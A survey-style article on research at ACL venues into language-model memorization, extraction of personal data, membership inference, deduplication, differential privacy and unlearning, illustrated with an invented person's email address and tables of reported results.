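# Privacy, memorization and unlearning research at Association for Computational Linguistics venues

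## What does privacy research at ACL venues study?

Developers train language models, which are programs that continue text, on enormous collections of writing. These collections usually contain text that someone doesn't want circulated, such as home addresses, medical notes and whole copyrighted books. Privacy research in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing concerned with human language, studies how much of this text a trained model can reproduce, how an outsider could extract it, and what developers can do about it. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scientific society, has published much of this research through its conferences and workshops.

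### How a model comes to store a passage

Take an invented person, Marta Ilves, whose email address, milves84@example.org, appears on an old web page. The training program splits the page into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The program then shifts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. Written out, training lowers the loss

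$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$.

For most sentences, general regularities do the job. A model with a good grasp of English grammar puts a fair amount of probability on the right word even in a sentence it has never met. But nothing in English predicts the "84" in Marta's address. The model can lower its loss on those digits only by storing them, and every further copy of the page pushes the parameters the same way again. (Had the address been marta.ilves@example.org, a model could have guessed it from her name, which is one reason researchers argue over what a leaked address proves.)

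This kind of storage is also part of what makes models useful. Ammar Khodja and colleagues, in the proceedings of L2M2 (2025), a workshop on memorization, point out that a model which completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" must hold that fact somewhere in its parameters. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) studied the memorization of entire books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, testing 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the opening few words were enough to recover nearly all of it.

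Memorization means that a model stores particular training text and gives it unusually high probability. In verbatim memorization, the model reproduces the text exactly, usually for some minimum length. *Obliviate* (2025), a paper on protecting copyrighted text, counts a passage as memorized verbatim if the model, given a prefix of $\ell$ tokens from it, assigns the rest a probability above a chosen threshold $\beta$. For Marta, the prefix might be "For questions about the programme, write to" and the rest her address.

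Extraction means getting such text out of the model. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) calls a string extractable with $k$ tokens of context if some $k$-token prompt makes the model produce it when the model always picks its most probable next token. The paper also uses exposure, a finer measure that doesn't require the model to generate any text. Suppose an auditor lists 1,024 addresses of the same form, including Marta's, and ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each. Exposure is $\log_2$ of the number of candidates minus $\log_2$ of the true address's rank, so it is 10 if her address ranks first and 0 if it ranks last.

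In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and only tries to judge from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data. This alone can do harm. If a hospital trained the model on letters to its cancer patients, showing that a letter to Marta was among them reveals her diagnosis. Researchers usually score these attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.0.

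Marta's address is personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that identifies a person. Plenty of PII is harmless where it first appeared but can become harmful when a model reproduces it elsewhere.

### Three points at which to intervene

Developers can clean the data before training by finding and masking addresses and phone numbers, or by removing repeated pages, which researchers call deduplication. With the repeats removed, Marta's address might appear in the training data once instead of forty times. Cleaning takes fewer resources than the methods described below, but detectors miss some of the details they are designed to find, and a person can remain identifiable from details that no detector covers.

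They can also limit what training is able to absorb. The formal version is differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much one record can change what a system outputs. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in Marta's record, and $M$ a randomized training procedure. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

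A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including Marta's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At $\varepsilon = 8$, a common setting in experiments, the permitted factor is nearly 3,000, so much of the protection such a model gives in practice comes from luck or the attacker's limits. The usual training method caps how far any single example can move the parameters and then adds random noise. The bound applies to a single record. If forty records contain Marta's address, her guarantee is far weaker than the stated $\varepsilon$, so cleaning the data still matters.

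The remaining option is to change the model after training. Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it. The data to forget, here every page with Marta's address, form the forget set. A retain set holds data on which performance should stay the same. Ideally, researchers would compare the result with a reference model retrained from scratch without the forget set. If the reference model could guess an address from a name, the unlearned model is allowed to guess it too.

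Demand for unlearning comes partly from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. An organisation can delete a person's row from a database, but in a model, that person's address is spread over parameters that also serve for everything else. By the time the person asks for erasure, it is too late to clean the data or add noise during training. The developer can retrain the model, which is expensive to do for each request, filter its outputs, which leaves the address in the parameters, or try to unlearn the address. *New Advances in Trustworthy AI*, from the Irish research centre ADAPT, describes one attempt at unlearning, in which Esen Kurt and Haithem Afli pair a retention objective with a "suppression" objective. The term fits, but a right to erasure would seem to require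 more than suppression. Courts and regulators will have to decide how far the right applies to a model's parameters.

### What counts as an ACL venue

The society runs its annual meeting, also called ACL, and sister conferences including EMNLP (on empirical methods), NAACL (the North American chapter's conference) and EACL (the European chapter's). Many of these conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, in which authors get reviews from a central pool of reviewers and then commit the reviewed paper to a particular conference.

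A paper that goes through this process can appear in the main conference or in Findings, a companion publication. ACL-IJCNLP 2021's *Accptance Decision* (2021) describes Findings papers as ones that the main conference did not accept but that reviewers still judged solid, with enough substance and novelty to publish. That year the main conference accepted 21.3% of 3,350 full submissions, and Findings accepted another 14.9%. Workshops are smaller, select their own papers and often welcome early work. PrivateNLP's *The Sixth Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that the 2025 privacy workshop accepted nine of 13 submissions. Workshop acceptance is weaker evidence about a paper than main conference acceptance, though the categories overlap. For example, *Controlling What You Share* (Ramirez, Birch and Titov, 2026), about a small local model that hides private details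 in a user's query before sending it on, was published in Findings and also presented at the 2026 workshop.

### The PrivateNLP workshop

The Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing (PrivateNLP) is the ACL's longest-running meeting on these questions, but it began at another society's conference. The first edition, PrivateNLP (2020), took place in Houston on 7 February 2020 alongside WSDM, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on web search and data mining. That association also published the organisers' summary, Feyisetan, Ghanavati and Thaine (2020), *Workshop on Privacy in NLP (PrivateNLP 2020)*. The second edition was held online with EMNLP on 20 November 2020, and every later edition has appeared in the ACL's archive.

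That archive's page, *Workshop on Privacy in NLP (PrivateNLP)*, lists a small and uneven series. Excluding front matter, which the archive counts as a paper, the second edition had five papers, the 2021 edition had seven and the 2022 edition had four. The 2022 meeting, at NAACL in Seattle, included a survey of differential privacy for text by Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2022), *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing The Story So Far*. There was no edition in 2023. The fifth edition, at ACL in Bangkok in August 2024, had 18 papers. The sixth, at NAACL in Albuquerque, had eight, and the seventh, at ACL in San Diego on 3 July 2026, had ten.

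The sixth workshop was probably on 4 May 2025. The workshop's site, PrivateNLP's *Sixth Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (2025), gives the date as Sunday 4 May and includes a timetable for the day, and 4 May was a Sunday that year. The proceedings give 4 April, probably by mistake.

Two of the four editors of the first proceedings, Oluwaseyi Feyisetan and Oleg Rokhlenko, worked at Amazon. The 2026 organisers all came from universities: Ivan Habernal (Bochum), Sepideh Ghanavati and Sara Haghighi (Maine), Krithika Ramesh (Johns Hopkins), Timour Igamberdiev (Vienna) and Shomir Wilson (Pennsylvania State). Ghanavati also co-edited the first proceedings.

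The topics have changed with the technology. In early 2020 the PrivateNLP workshop invited work on detecting personal information in text, and on applying differential privacy and homomorphic encryption (computing on data without decrypting it) to word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that systems then relied on. By 2025 the call for papers covered extraction attacks, federated learning and privacy regulation. PrivateNLP's *Seventh Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (2026) added memorization of private information, unlearning, and auditing of privacy methods. But none of the 14 talks that year had "unlearning" in its title, and most ACL work on unlearning appears elsewhere.

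The talks covered a broad range of topics. Michael-Andrei Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues presented memorization tests for detecting copyrighted data. Shahriar Shayesteh and Shomir Wilson asked whether tool schemas, the forms an AI agent fills in when it calls another program, lead it to share more about a user than it needs to.

Stefan Arnold's talk covered differentially private rewriting, in which a language model paraphrases a text with enough randomness to hide who wrote it or what it was about. In *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, Arnold (2026) ran 9,691 web documents through two such rewriters and counted 67 grammatical features before and after. Both rewriters largely kept the topic but stripped out personal pronouns, direct questions and references to time and place, so chatty or persuasive writing read more like a report. As Arnold relaxed the privacy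 setting, the output of the rewriter that replaces words using their full context moved back towards human style. The output of the other, which generates its paraphrase from left to right, never did, and Arnold suspects this is because its developers tuned it on a narrow set of paraphrases. The loss of style could well affect adoption. Meisenbacher and colleagues surveyed 721 laypeople and found them highly sensitive to whether privatized text still reads coherently (PrivateNLP, *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing*, 2025).

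Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) show in *Safer Reasoning Traces* that a model can leak an address without having memorized it. They placed invented personal details in the prompt and counted how often six models, released in 2024 and 2025, repeated them. The average rate across 11 kinds of PII was 52.3% with a plain request and 86.3% with a prompt that demanded step-by-step reasoning. For email addresses in Llama 3.3, the rate rose from 1% to 100%. The reasoning prompt also used different wording and required a structured output format, so reasoning may not explain the whole rise. Still, the results show that a model that rarely repeats personal details under one prompt may often do so under another. Unlearning would not protect Marta from this kind of leak, because the model need not have been trained on her address.

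### Models adapted to private data

The 2026 keynote speaker, Franziska Boenisch of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, addressed a case between these two, in which an organisation takes a model that someone else pretrained on public text and adapts it to its own sensitive records. She argued that some privacy risk remains even when this adaptation uses differential privacy, and that the size of the risk depends on the adaptation method and on how much the private data differ from the pretraining data. She concluded that organisations need to audit the adapted model as well as state an $\varepsilon$.

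Marek, Boenisch and colleagues adapted Pythia 1B, a small open model with known training data, in four ways and then ran a strong membership inference attack. Without differential privacy, the attack was nearly perfect. At $\varepsilon = 8$, its average AUC was as follows.

| What the adaptation trains | Private data unlike pretraining data | Private data like pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| A learned prefix (prefix tuning) | 0.63 | 0.90 |
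| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| All parameters | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| The last layer only | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that the closer the private data are to the pretraining data, the higher the risk at the same privacy guarantee. The averages support this, at 0.78 for close data and 0.73 for unlike data. But the last row shows the opposite, and the "unlike" column covers only two datasets, so the finding about the choice of method seems better supported. Surprisingly, text the model had already seen in pretraining leaked no more than fresh text from the same source (0.76 against 0.77). All these figures assume an attacker who can adapt a comparison model on similar private data. When the attacker had only the public Pythia model for comparison, the averages at $\varepsilon = 8$ fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing.

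### A workshop on memorization itself

PrivateNLP treats memorization as one privacy problem among many, while the First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization (L2M2) was devoted to it. L2M2 met at ACL in Vienna on 1 August 2025, with 17 papers. It brought together people who had been working separately on where models store memorized text, how to edit or remove it, and what memorization means for copyright, privacy and benchmarks whose answers have ended up in training data. There appears to have been no second L2M2 in 2026. A separate series at ICML, a machine learning conference outside the ACL, held *The Second Workshop on the Impact of Memorization on Trustworthy Foundation Models* (2026) on 11 July, with Boenisch among its organisers.

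Two of the invited talks at L2M2, with abstracts in *The First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization* (2025), questioned the definitions most of the field uses. Yanai Elazar argued that word-for-word copying is rare, and that models far more often absorb statistical patterns from their sources, such as the recurring sentence templates of news prose. Niloofar Mireshghallah described "assisted memorization", in which a model starts to produce PII it had not revealed before, after being fine-tuned on different data. If that is right, a test that finds no trace of Marta's address today is weak evidence that the same model won't reveal it after its next round of training.

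## How much training text do models memorize, and does it expose personal data?

One way to estimate how much a model has memorized is to let it write without a prompt, then search the training data for long strings of its output. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021, published at ACL 2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues did this with models they had trained themselves and traced much of the copying to text that was repeated in the training data.

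### Finding and removing repeats

Web text contains a lot of repetition. In C4, a large collection of web pages, Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times, even though C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs.

The team joined all the documents into one sequence and built a suffix array, which lists every ending of the sequence in alphabetical order, because comparing every passage with every other would take far too long. If a string occurs twice, two endings begin with it, and sorting puts them next to each other, so a single pass down the list comparing neighbours finds every repeat. For example, the endings of "banana", in order, are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana, and they start at letters 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. The neighbours "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs at both letter 4 and letter 2.

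The team removed repeated strings of 50 tokens or more. Very short matches are mostly common phrases, but when they checked 25-token matches by hand, they found no accidental ones. They doubled that length to be safe.

Exact matching misses pages that differ by a few words, such as flight adverts in which a program has filled in different cities. For these the team used MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap. It treats each document as a set of five-word sequences. The similarity $s$ of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function gives every sequence a pseudo-random number, and MinHash keeps the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability $s$. The team repeated this with 9,000 hash functions, sorted the results into 450 groups of 20, and flagged a pair if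 all 20 numbers agreed in at least one group. A given group agrees with probability $s^{20}$, so

$$\Pr(\text{flagged}) = 1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}.$$

At $s = 0.8$, a single group agrees only about 1.2% of the time, but there are 450 groups, so the pair is flagged about 99.5% of the time. The chance of being flagged falls to 30% at $s = 0.7$ and 1.6% at $s = 0.6$, so the formula works as a fairly sharp cutoff. The team then computed each flagged pair's true overlap, along with a similarity score based on how many edits would turn one document into the other, and required both to be above 0.8.

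They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of C4 and drew 100,000 unprompted samples from each model. A token counted as memorized if it belonged to a 50-token string that appeared word for word in the training data.

| Training data | Memorized tokens after one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
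| Repeated 50-token strings removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass through the training data, deduplication had cut copying by a factor of 10 or 14, depending on the method. After two passes, the factors were 6 and 9. Copying rose in the deduplicated models after the second pass, which might be because that pass repeats the text, but it fell in the original model. With only one large model per dataset, it is hard to draw a firmer conclusion. The models trained on less text predicted new text about as well as the original model, and sometimes better.

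Prompting produced much more memorized text. Given the first 32 tokens of a training document that had duplicates, the original model produced a near copy of what followed over 40% of the time.

Lee and colleagues did not distinguish harmful copying from harmless, and much of what they saw looked innocuous. They also warn that deduplication does not make bank passwords or medical records safe to train on, and that such data should never be in a training set. The 50-token threshold is one reason for caution. Deduplication would remove most of forty copies of a page containing Marta's address, but both methods would leave all forty mentions in place if they appeared on different pages with different wording around them.

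### Does one copy suffice?

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (ICML 2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel measured how steeply copying rises with repetition. They generated text from models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character training string appeared. The models produced strings with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as strings with one copy. A model that matched the frequencies in its data would produce them only ten times as often. They also drew a million samples from each of two of Lee's models. The model trained on original C4 produced 1,427,212 different training strings of 400 characters, and the model trained without exact repeats produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

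Kandpal and colleagues report that membership inference, measured by AUC, was close to guessing for generated strings that had only one copy in the training data. But AUC averages over all thresholds. At a strict threshold that wrongly flagged one string in 1,000, the best attack still caught 10% of the single-copy strings, compared with 60% of the heavily repeated ones. An attacker who needs only a few confident hits could therefore succeed even on strings that appear once.

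Text that recurs across the web tends to be boilerplate, which is easy to predict, so counts of natural repeats can be misleading. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (EMNLP 2024), Huang, Yang and Potts avoided this problem by inserting text themselves. They took partly trained versions of Pythia, the family of open models that Marek and colleagues later used, and continued training each one twice, once on the original data as a control and once on the same data with new passages inserted at set intervals. The passages were 256-token extracts from web pages newer than Pythia's training data, along with shuffled versions of the same extracts.

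After seeing a passage once, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced on average only 12 tokens in a row at its peak, or 5 if the passage was shuffled. The experiment used 128 texts per training step. Pythia's real training used 1,024, which further weakens the effect of any one text. Huang and colleagues conclude that models up to this size are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one copy. They also examined by hand the rare strings that Pythia does reproduce. Of these, 54% were filled-in templates, 21% were variants of more common text, and most of the rest followed a pattern such as a number sequence. Either the search had missed other copies, or the model could already write the string before seeing it in training.

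Better models memorized more. Later versions of a model reproduced longer stretches of text than earlier ones, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40. Ordinary passages were usually easier to memorize than shuffled ones, which suggests that the model uses what it has learned about English to store them.

To test this, the team copied internal states from a treatment model into its control, which had never trained on the planted passages. This often made the control produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but never a whole passage. In most layers, more than half of these successes still occurred when the layer computed with the control model's parameters. The control already predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly without the copied states. Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim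 memorization is closely tied to a model's general ability and will be very hard to remove without damaging that ability. They ran the copying experiment on their smallest model, so the mechanism is less certain than the behaviour.

If a good model can fill in so much by itself, then reproducing a training string does not prove that the model memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, turn this worry into a test, and their paper is a fair guide to where measurement now stands. They score a training passage by the probability the model gives it, and score $N$ similar passages that the model cannot have trained on, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training data ends. The test then computes

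$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of outside passages that score at least as high}}{N + 1}.$$

If a training passage is compared with 99 passages from outside the training data and ranks above all of them, it gets a value of 0.01. Had it not been in the training data, it would rank that high only one time in a hundred.

They applied this test to OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. The model correctly supplied the last 10 tokens of 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages it was trained on, but the false-positive rate, measured on passages outside the training data, was 1.84%. So about 24% of the apparent memorization was ordinary prediction. The test can also count a passage as memorized when its probability is far too low for anyone to extract it by sampling. For 50-token passages from books in Llama 3.1 70B, that probability can be as low as $10^{-27}$. A passage that fails the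 test may still be in the model, since another prompt might produce it. Email addresses are often no longer than 10 tokens, so counts of leaked addresses need the same check for false positives.

### Recalling an address and guessing one

*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) drew a distinction between memorization and association that most later work relies on. (Jie Huang, the first author, is not the Jing Huang of the planting experiments.) Memorization means that a model reproduces an address when given the text that preceded it in training, while association means that it produces the address when given only the owner's name. Association is more dangerous because an attacker usually has a name but seldom has the training text.

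Their study, in Findings of EMNLP 2022, used GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data include emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They left out Enron's own email addresses, nearly all of which follow the pattern firstname.lastname, and kept 3,238 name and address pairs. The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, gave these results.

| What the attacker supplies | Correct addresses | Share |
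|---|---|---|
| The 50 tokens before the address | 177 | 5.47% |
| The 200 tokens before the address | 285 | 8.80% |
| The name, in a plain sentence | 1 | 0.03% |
| The name, laid out like an email header | 40 | 1.24% |
| The name, the domain and five example addresses | 1,200 | 37.06% |
| The same, with a simple rule in place of the model | 1,517 | 46.85% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models memorize addresses but rarely connect them with their owners, so the risk to any particular person is low. The last two rows support this conclusion. When an attacker knows where someone works and has a few colleagues' addresses, a rule that copies the colleagues' pattern does better than the model. Huang and colleagues add that anyone who already has the 200 tokens before an address can probably read the address too. That holds for public text, but a model trained on private text can still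 produce an address by accident. Of the 285 addresses in the second row, 42 fitted none of the 28 common patterns the team had listed, so they are hard to explain as guesses.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, an ACL paper, go further and argue that guessing from cues in the prompt explains most reported leaks. They score how much of the target the prompt already gives away. For a prompt $p$ and a piece of personal data $s$, both in lower case and without punctuation, the overlap is

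$$c(s, p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string that occurs in both } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}.$$

For an email address, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leaving out the ending (such as .org), and average the two scores, weighted by length. If the prompt is "The email of Marta Ilves is" and her real address is milves84@example.org, the prompt shares 5 of the 8 characters before the @ sign ("ilves") and 1 of the 7 letters in "example", so the overlap is 6/15, or 0.40. For marta.ilves@example.org it would be 0.65. For marta.ilves@gmail.com it would be 0.93, partly because the word "email" in the prompt contains four of the five letters of "gmail".

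Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models, all trained on a public dataset, in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses (527) and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The correctly completed email addresses had an average overlap of 0.90 with their prompts, compared with 0.50 for the rest. Among cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was nearly zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers came from prompts containing a fax number that differed by one or two digits. Given only a name, the same model produced the correct email address about 0.06% of the time, and around 80% of those were Gmail addresses.

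The paper's strongest evidence is a comparison with data outside the training set. The team collected 16,826 more examples and removed any address that had appeared in training. At each level of overlap, the model completed these about as often as it completed the training examples. If memorization had contributed much, the model should have completed the training examples more often.

That argument is strong for these models, but they are small and old by current standards, and copying of both planted and natural text grows with scale. In Luo's own results, email hits rise from 0.23% in the smallest model to 1.08% in the largest. A check on GPT-J, an English model with 6 billion parameters, found a similar pattern but does little to extend the range. Some low-overlap hits also remained. The appendix lists a Belarusian email address that the largest model completed at an overlap of zero,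 and an English phone number at 0.20.

A high overlap also doesn't rule out memorization. If marta.ilves@gmail.com appeared on hundreds of pages, a model might well have stored it, but a filter on overlap would discard the case. Addresses on real web pages usually appear next to their owners' names, so the filter discards many of the most typical cases. The comparison with outside data answers this objection for the average address, but it can't establish whether a model memorized Marta's.

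A correct guess can still do harm. If strangers write to Marta at an address that a model supplied, it doesn't matter to her whether the model had stored the address or guessed it. But the remedy is different, because removing her pages from the training data would not stop a guess, while filtering the model's output might. It also matters how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do, and in the Enron experiment a simple rule did better than the model. Models can also leak personal data without any cue. When the team asked the 13-billion-parameter model to list phone numbers, 2,074 of its answers were real. Luo and colleagues call this negligible because it was only 0.28% of the output, but the low rate is little help to the people whose numbers were exposed.

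### Names in hospital records

Luo and colleagues looked only at pretraining. Organisations often fine-tune models on smaller, more sensitive collections, and may train on each record many times. In the EACL paper *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied names that appear in the input but don't belong in the answer. In their main experiment, models learned to write follow-up plans from 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The team then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name in a patient record, plus the name's first letter, and counted how many different names it completed correctly.

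| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 9 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44 | 36 |

Szep and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models memorize such names, but these counts are weak evidence for that. The records are private, so the models in the first column had not been trained on them and must have completed names correctly because the names were common or the prompt contained cues. Fine-tuning added at most seven names, and in the three largest models the count fell. Total completions, which count a name each time it is repeated, rose from 25 to 91 in one run of Llama 3.2 1B, but only to between 29 and 36 in the other four.

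When a prompt presented the task as data recovery, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B produced 17,725 different names from somewhere in the dataset, only slightly more than the 17,282 it produced before fine-tuning.

Better evidence is that the model gave the true names a much higher probability after fine-tuning than before. But this might be because it learned what names in German hospital letters generally look like, and the study has no comparable patients outside the training data to rule that out. *TRAP* (2026) uses a design that would rule it out. It splits each dataset in half, fine-tunes one model on each half with the same recipe, and compares the two models on the sensitive words. Both models learn the style of the documents, but only one has trained on a given person's record.

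Repetition also predicted leaks poorly in the Munich data. A straight-line fit between how often a name occurred and how often the model produced it explained less than 24% of the variation. This seems at odds with Kandpal's steep curve, though Kandpal counted long identical strings, and a name can recur in many different sentences. Szep and colleagues suspect that context and usefulness for the task matter more than repetition. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the team raised the learning rate about tenfold.

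The team also tried several defences. In one, they trained the fine-tuned model to prefer text with the names masked over the original text. This cut the number of names completed by Llama 3.1 8B from 29 to 3. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average over five runs fell only from 14 to 13. The drop for the 8B model is hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to write a mask in place of a name may still have the name in its parameters.

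## How does unlearning try to make a model forget a text?

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on a passage, so the simplest way to make the model forget that passage is to raise the loss again. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon et al., ACL 2023) showed that this can work on language models. Much of the later work tries to limit the damage that raising the loss does to the model.

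### Running training backwards

The loss on a passage, written $L(\theta)$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, is the sum of $-\log P$ over its tokens. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes small steps in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. Unlearning by gradient ascent changes the minus to a plus, so each step on Marta's page makes "84" a little less probable after "milves". It also makes all the other words on the page less probable where they appear, including words like "the" that the model must still predict in other texts.

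Jang and colleagues used two measures to decide when to stop unlearning. Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly given all the true tokens before them. To compute extraction likelihood, they cut the passage at successive points, had the model continue from each cut, and averaged the share of $n$-token strings in each continuation that also occur in the true remainder.

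For example, a model might predict every next token in the five-token passage "drove on and on until" correctly except the last, where it predicts another "and". Its memorization accuracy is then 75%, because it gets three of the four next tokens right. With $n = 2$, the passage has three cuts.

| The model sees | It continues | Two-token strings found in the true remainder |
|---|---|---|
| drove | on and on and | 3 of 3 |
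| drove on | and on and | 1 of 2 |
| drove on and | on and | 0 of 1 |

The shares are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the extraction likelihood is 0.5. In the experiments, $n$ was 10.

Jang and colleagues count a passage as forgotten when its extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy are both no higher than the model's averages on 10,000 passages it has never seen. For their largest model, those averages were 5.5% for extraction likelihood and 34.0% for memorization accuracy. The second figure is high because a decent model correctly predicts about a third of the tokens in any text. When they unlearned several passages together, they applied the rule to the group's average, so individual passages could remain above the threshold.

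### What gradient ascent achieved

The team used GPT-Neo, the model family that Huang, Shao and Chang had searched for Enron addresses. They drew 32 passages of 200 tokens from a public collection of training text that is fairly easy to extract. They then ran gradient ascent until the group met the rule, and repeated this with five different samples. They also tested each model on nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks. The table gives averages before and after unlearning.

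| Model size | Extraction likelihood | Memorization accuracy | Classification accuracy | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9% → 1.0% | 77.4% → 27.4% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6% → 1.9% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4% → 1.6% | 93.4% → 31.0% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model forgot the passages and its benchmark scores hardly fell, while the smallest could barely hold a conversation afterwards. Larger models also needed fewer passes over the text, about 11 compared with 17. Unlearning took millions of times less computation than training a model of the same size from scratch.

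The perplexity results in the appendix are less reassuring. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. After unlearning, it rose on held-out text from 10.4 to 17.9 in the largest model and from 17.8 to 578 in the smallest. Jang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent flattens the model's probabilities without much changing which token is most likely. Multiple-choice benchmarks would detect little of this change, but anyone who samples text from the model might notice it.

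Forgetting 128 passages at once did much more harm. In the largest model, average classification accuracy fell from 52.3% to about 44%, with a range of 34.8% to 50.2% across the five samples. When Jang and colleagues split the same 128 passages into four groups of 32 and unlearned the groups one after another, accuracy barely fell. Earlier groups stayed forgotten, and later ones needed only one or two passes. They think this may be because the passages resemble each other. If so, the procedure may be suppressing a type of text as well as particular passages, which would be a problem for a developer who wanted to keep other text of that type.

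The effect of unlearning also depended on the kind of text. Jang and colleagues gave the 1.3-billion-parameter model ten unlearning passes over eight passages from each of eight sources. Classification accuracy fell by 0.4 points after the model unlearned lists of Enron email addresses and by 4.5 points after it unlearned patent backgrounds. Court opinions were hardest to forget, with an extraction likelihood still at 12.1% when most other sources had reached zero. Jang and colleagues suggest that unlearning structured text, such as email lists and code, does less damage than unlearning ordinary prose. This is tentative because they tested only five samples per source and results varied widely. Unlearning one sample of patent text lowered accuracy by 11 points, while another lowered it by 1.4.

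### Two comparisons and their limits

Jang and colleagues compared unlearning with differentially private decoding, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and mixes its next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. With enough mixing to meet the forgetting rule, the largest model's dialogue score fell to 6.9, compared with 11.1 after unlearning. The smallest model did better with decoding, scoring 7.3 compared with 2.6 after unlearning. Decoding adds noise to everything the model writes, so it can protect text nobody has identified as sensitive, whereas unlearning protects only the passages someone has listed.

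Jang and colleagues also compared unlearning with deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues had not released their deduplicated models, so Jang's team used the open OPT models, which were trained on part of a deduplicated version of GPT-Neo's data, along with other collections. The 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model had an extraction likelihood of 25.6% on the target passages, compared with 70.4% for GPT-Neo and 1.6% after unlearning. Jang and colleagues take OPT's lower figure than GPT-Neo's as confirmation that deduplication helps. But OPT may never have seen some of the passages, because it was trained on only part of that data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of removing repeats from the effect of different training data.

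Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold depends on which unseen passages they average over, and that real attackers may use more sophisticated methods than varying the prompt's length. They could not compare their method with a model pretrained under differential privacy, because none was openly available. They also cite work on image models in which removing some people's data made other people's data easier to attack, and they leave it to others to test whether this happens in language models.

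### Limiting the damage

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. As the probability of a token approaches zero, its loss grows without limit, so there is always more loss to gain by pushing further, even after the model has started to produce nonsense. *Negative Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper on this collapse, weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. If $r$ is the passage's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, the method multiplies the gradient-ascent step by

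$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting. The factor is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, it has dropped to about 0.02 by the time the passage is a hundredth as probable as it was.

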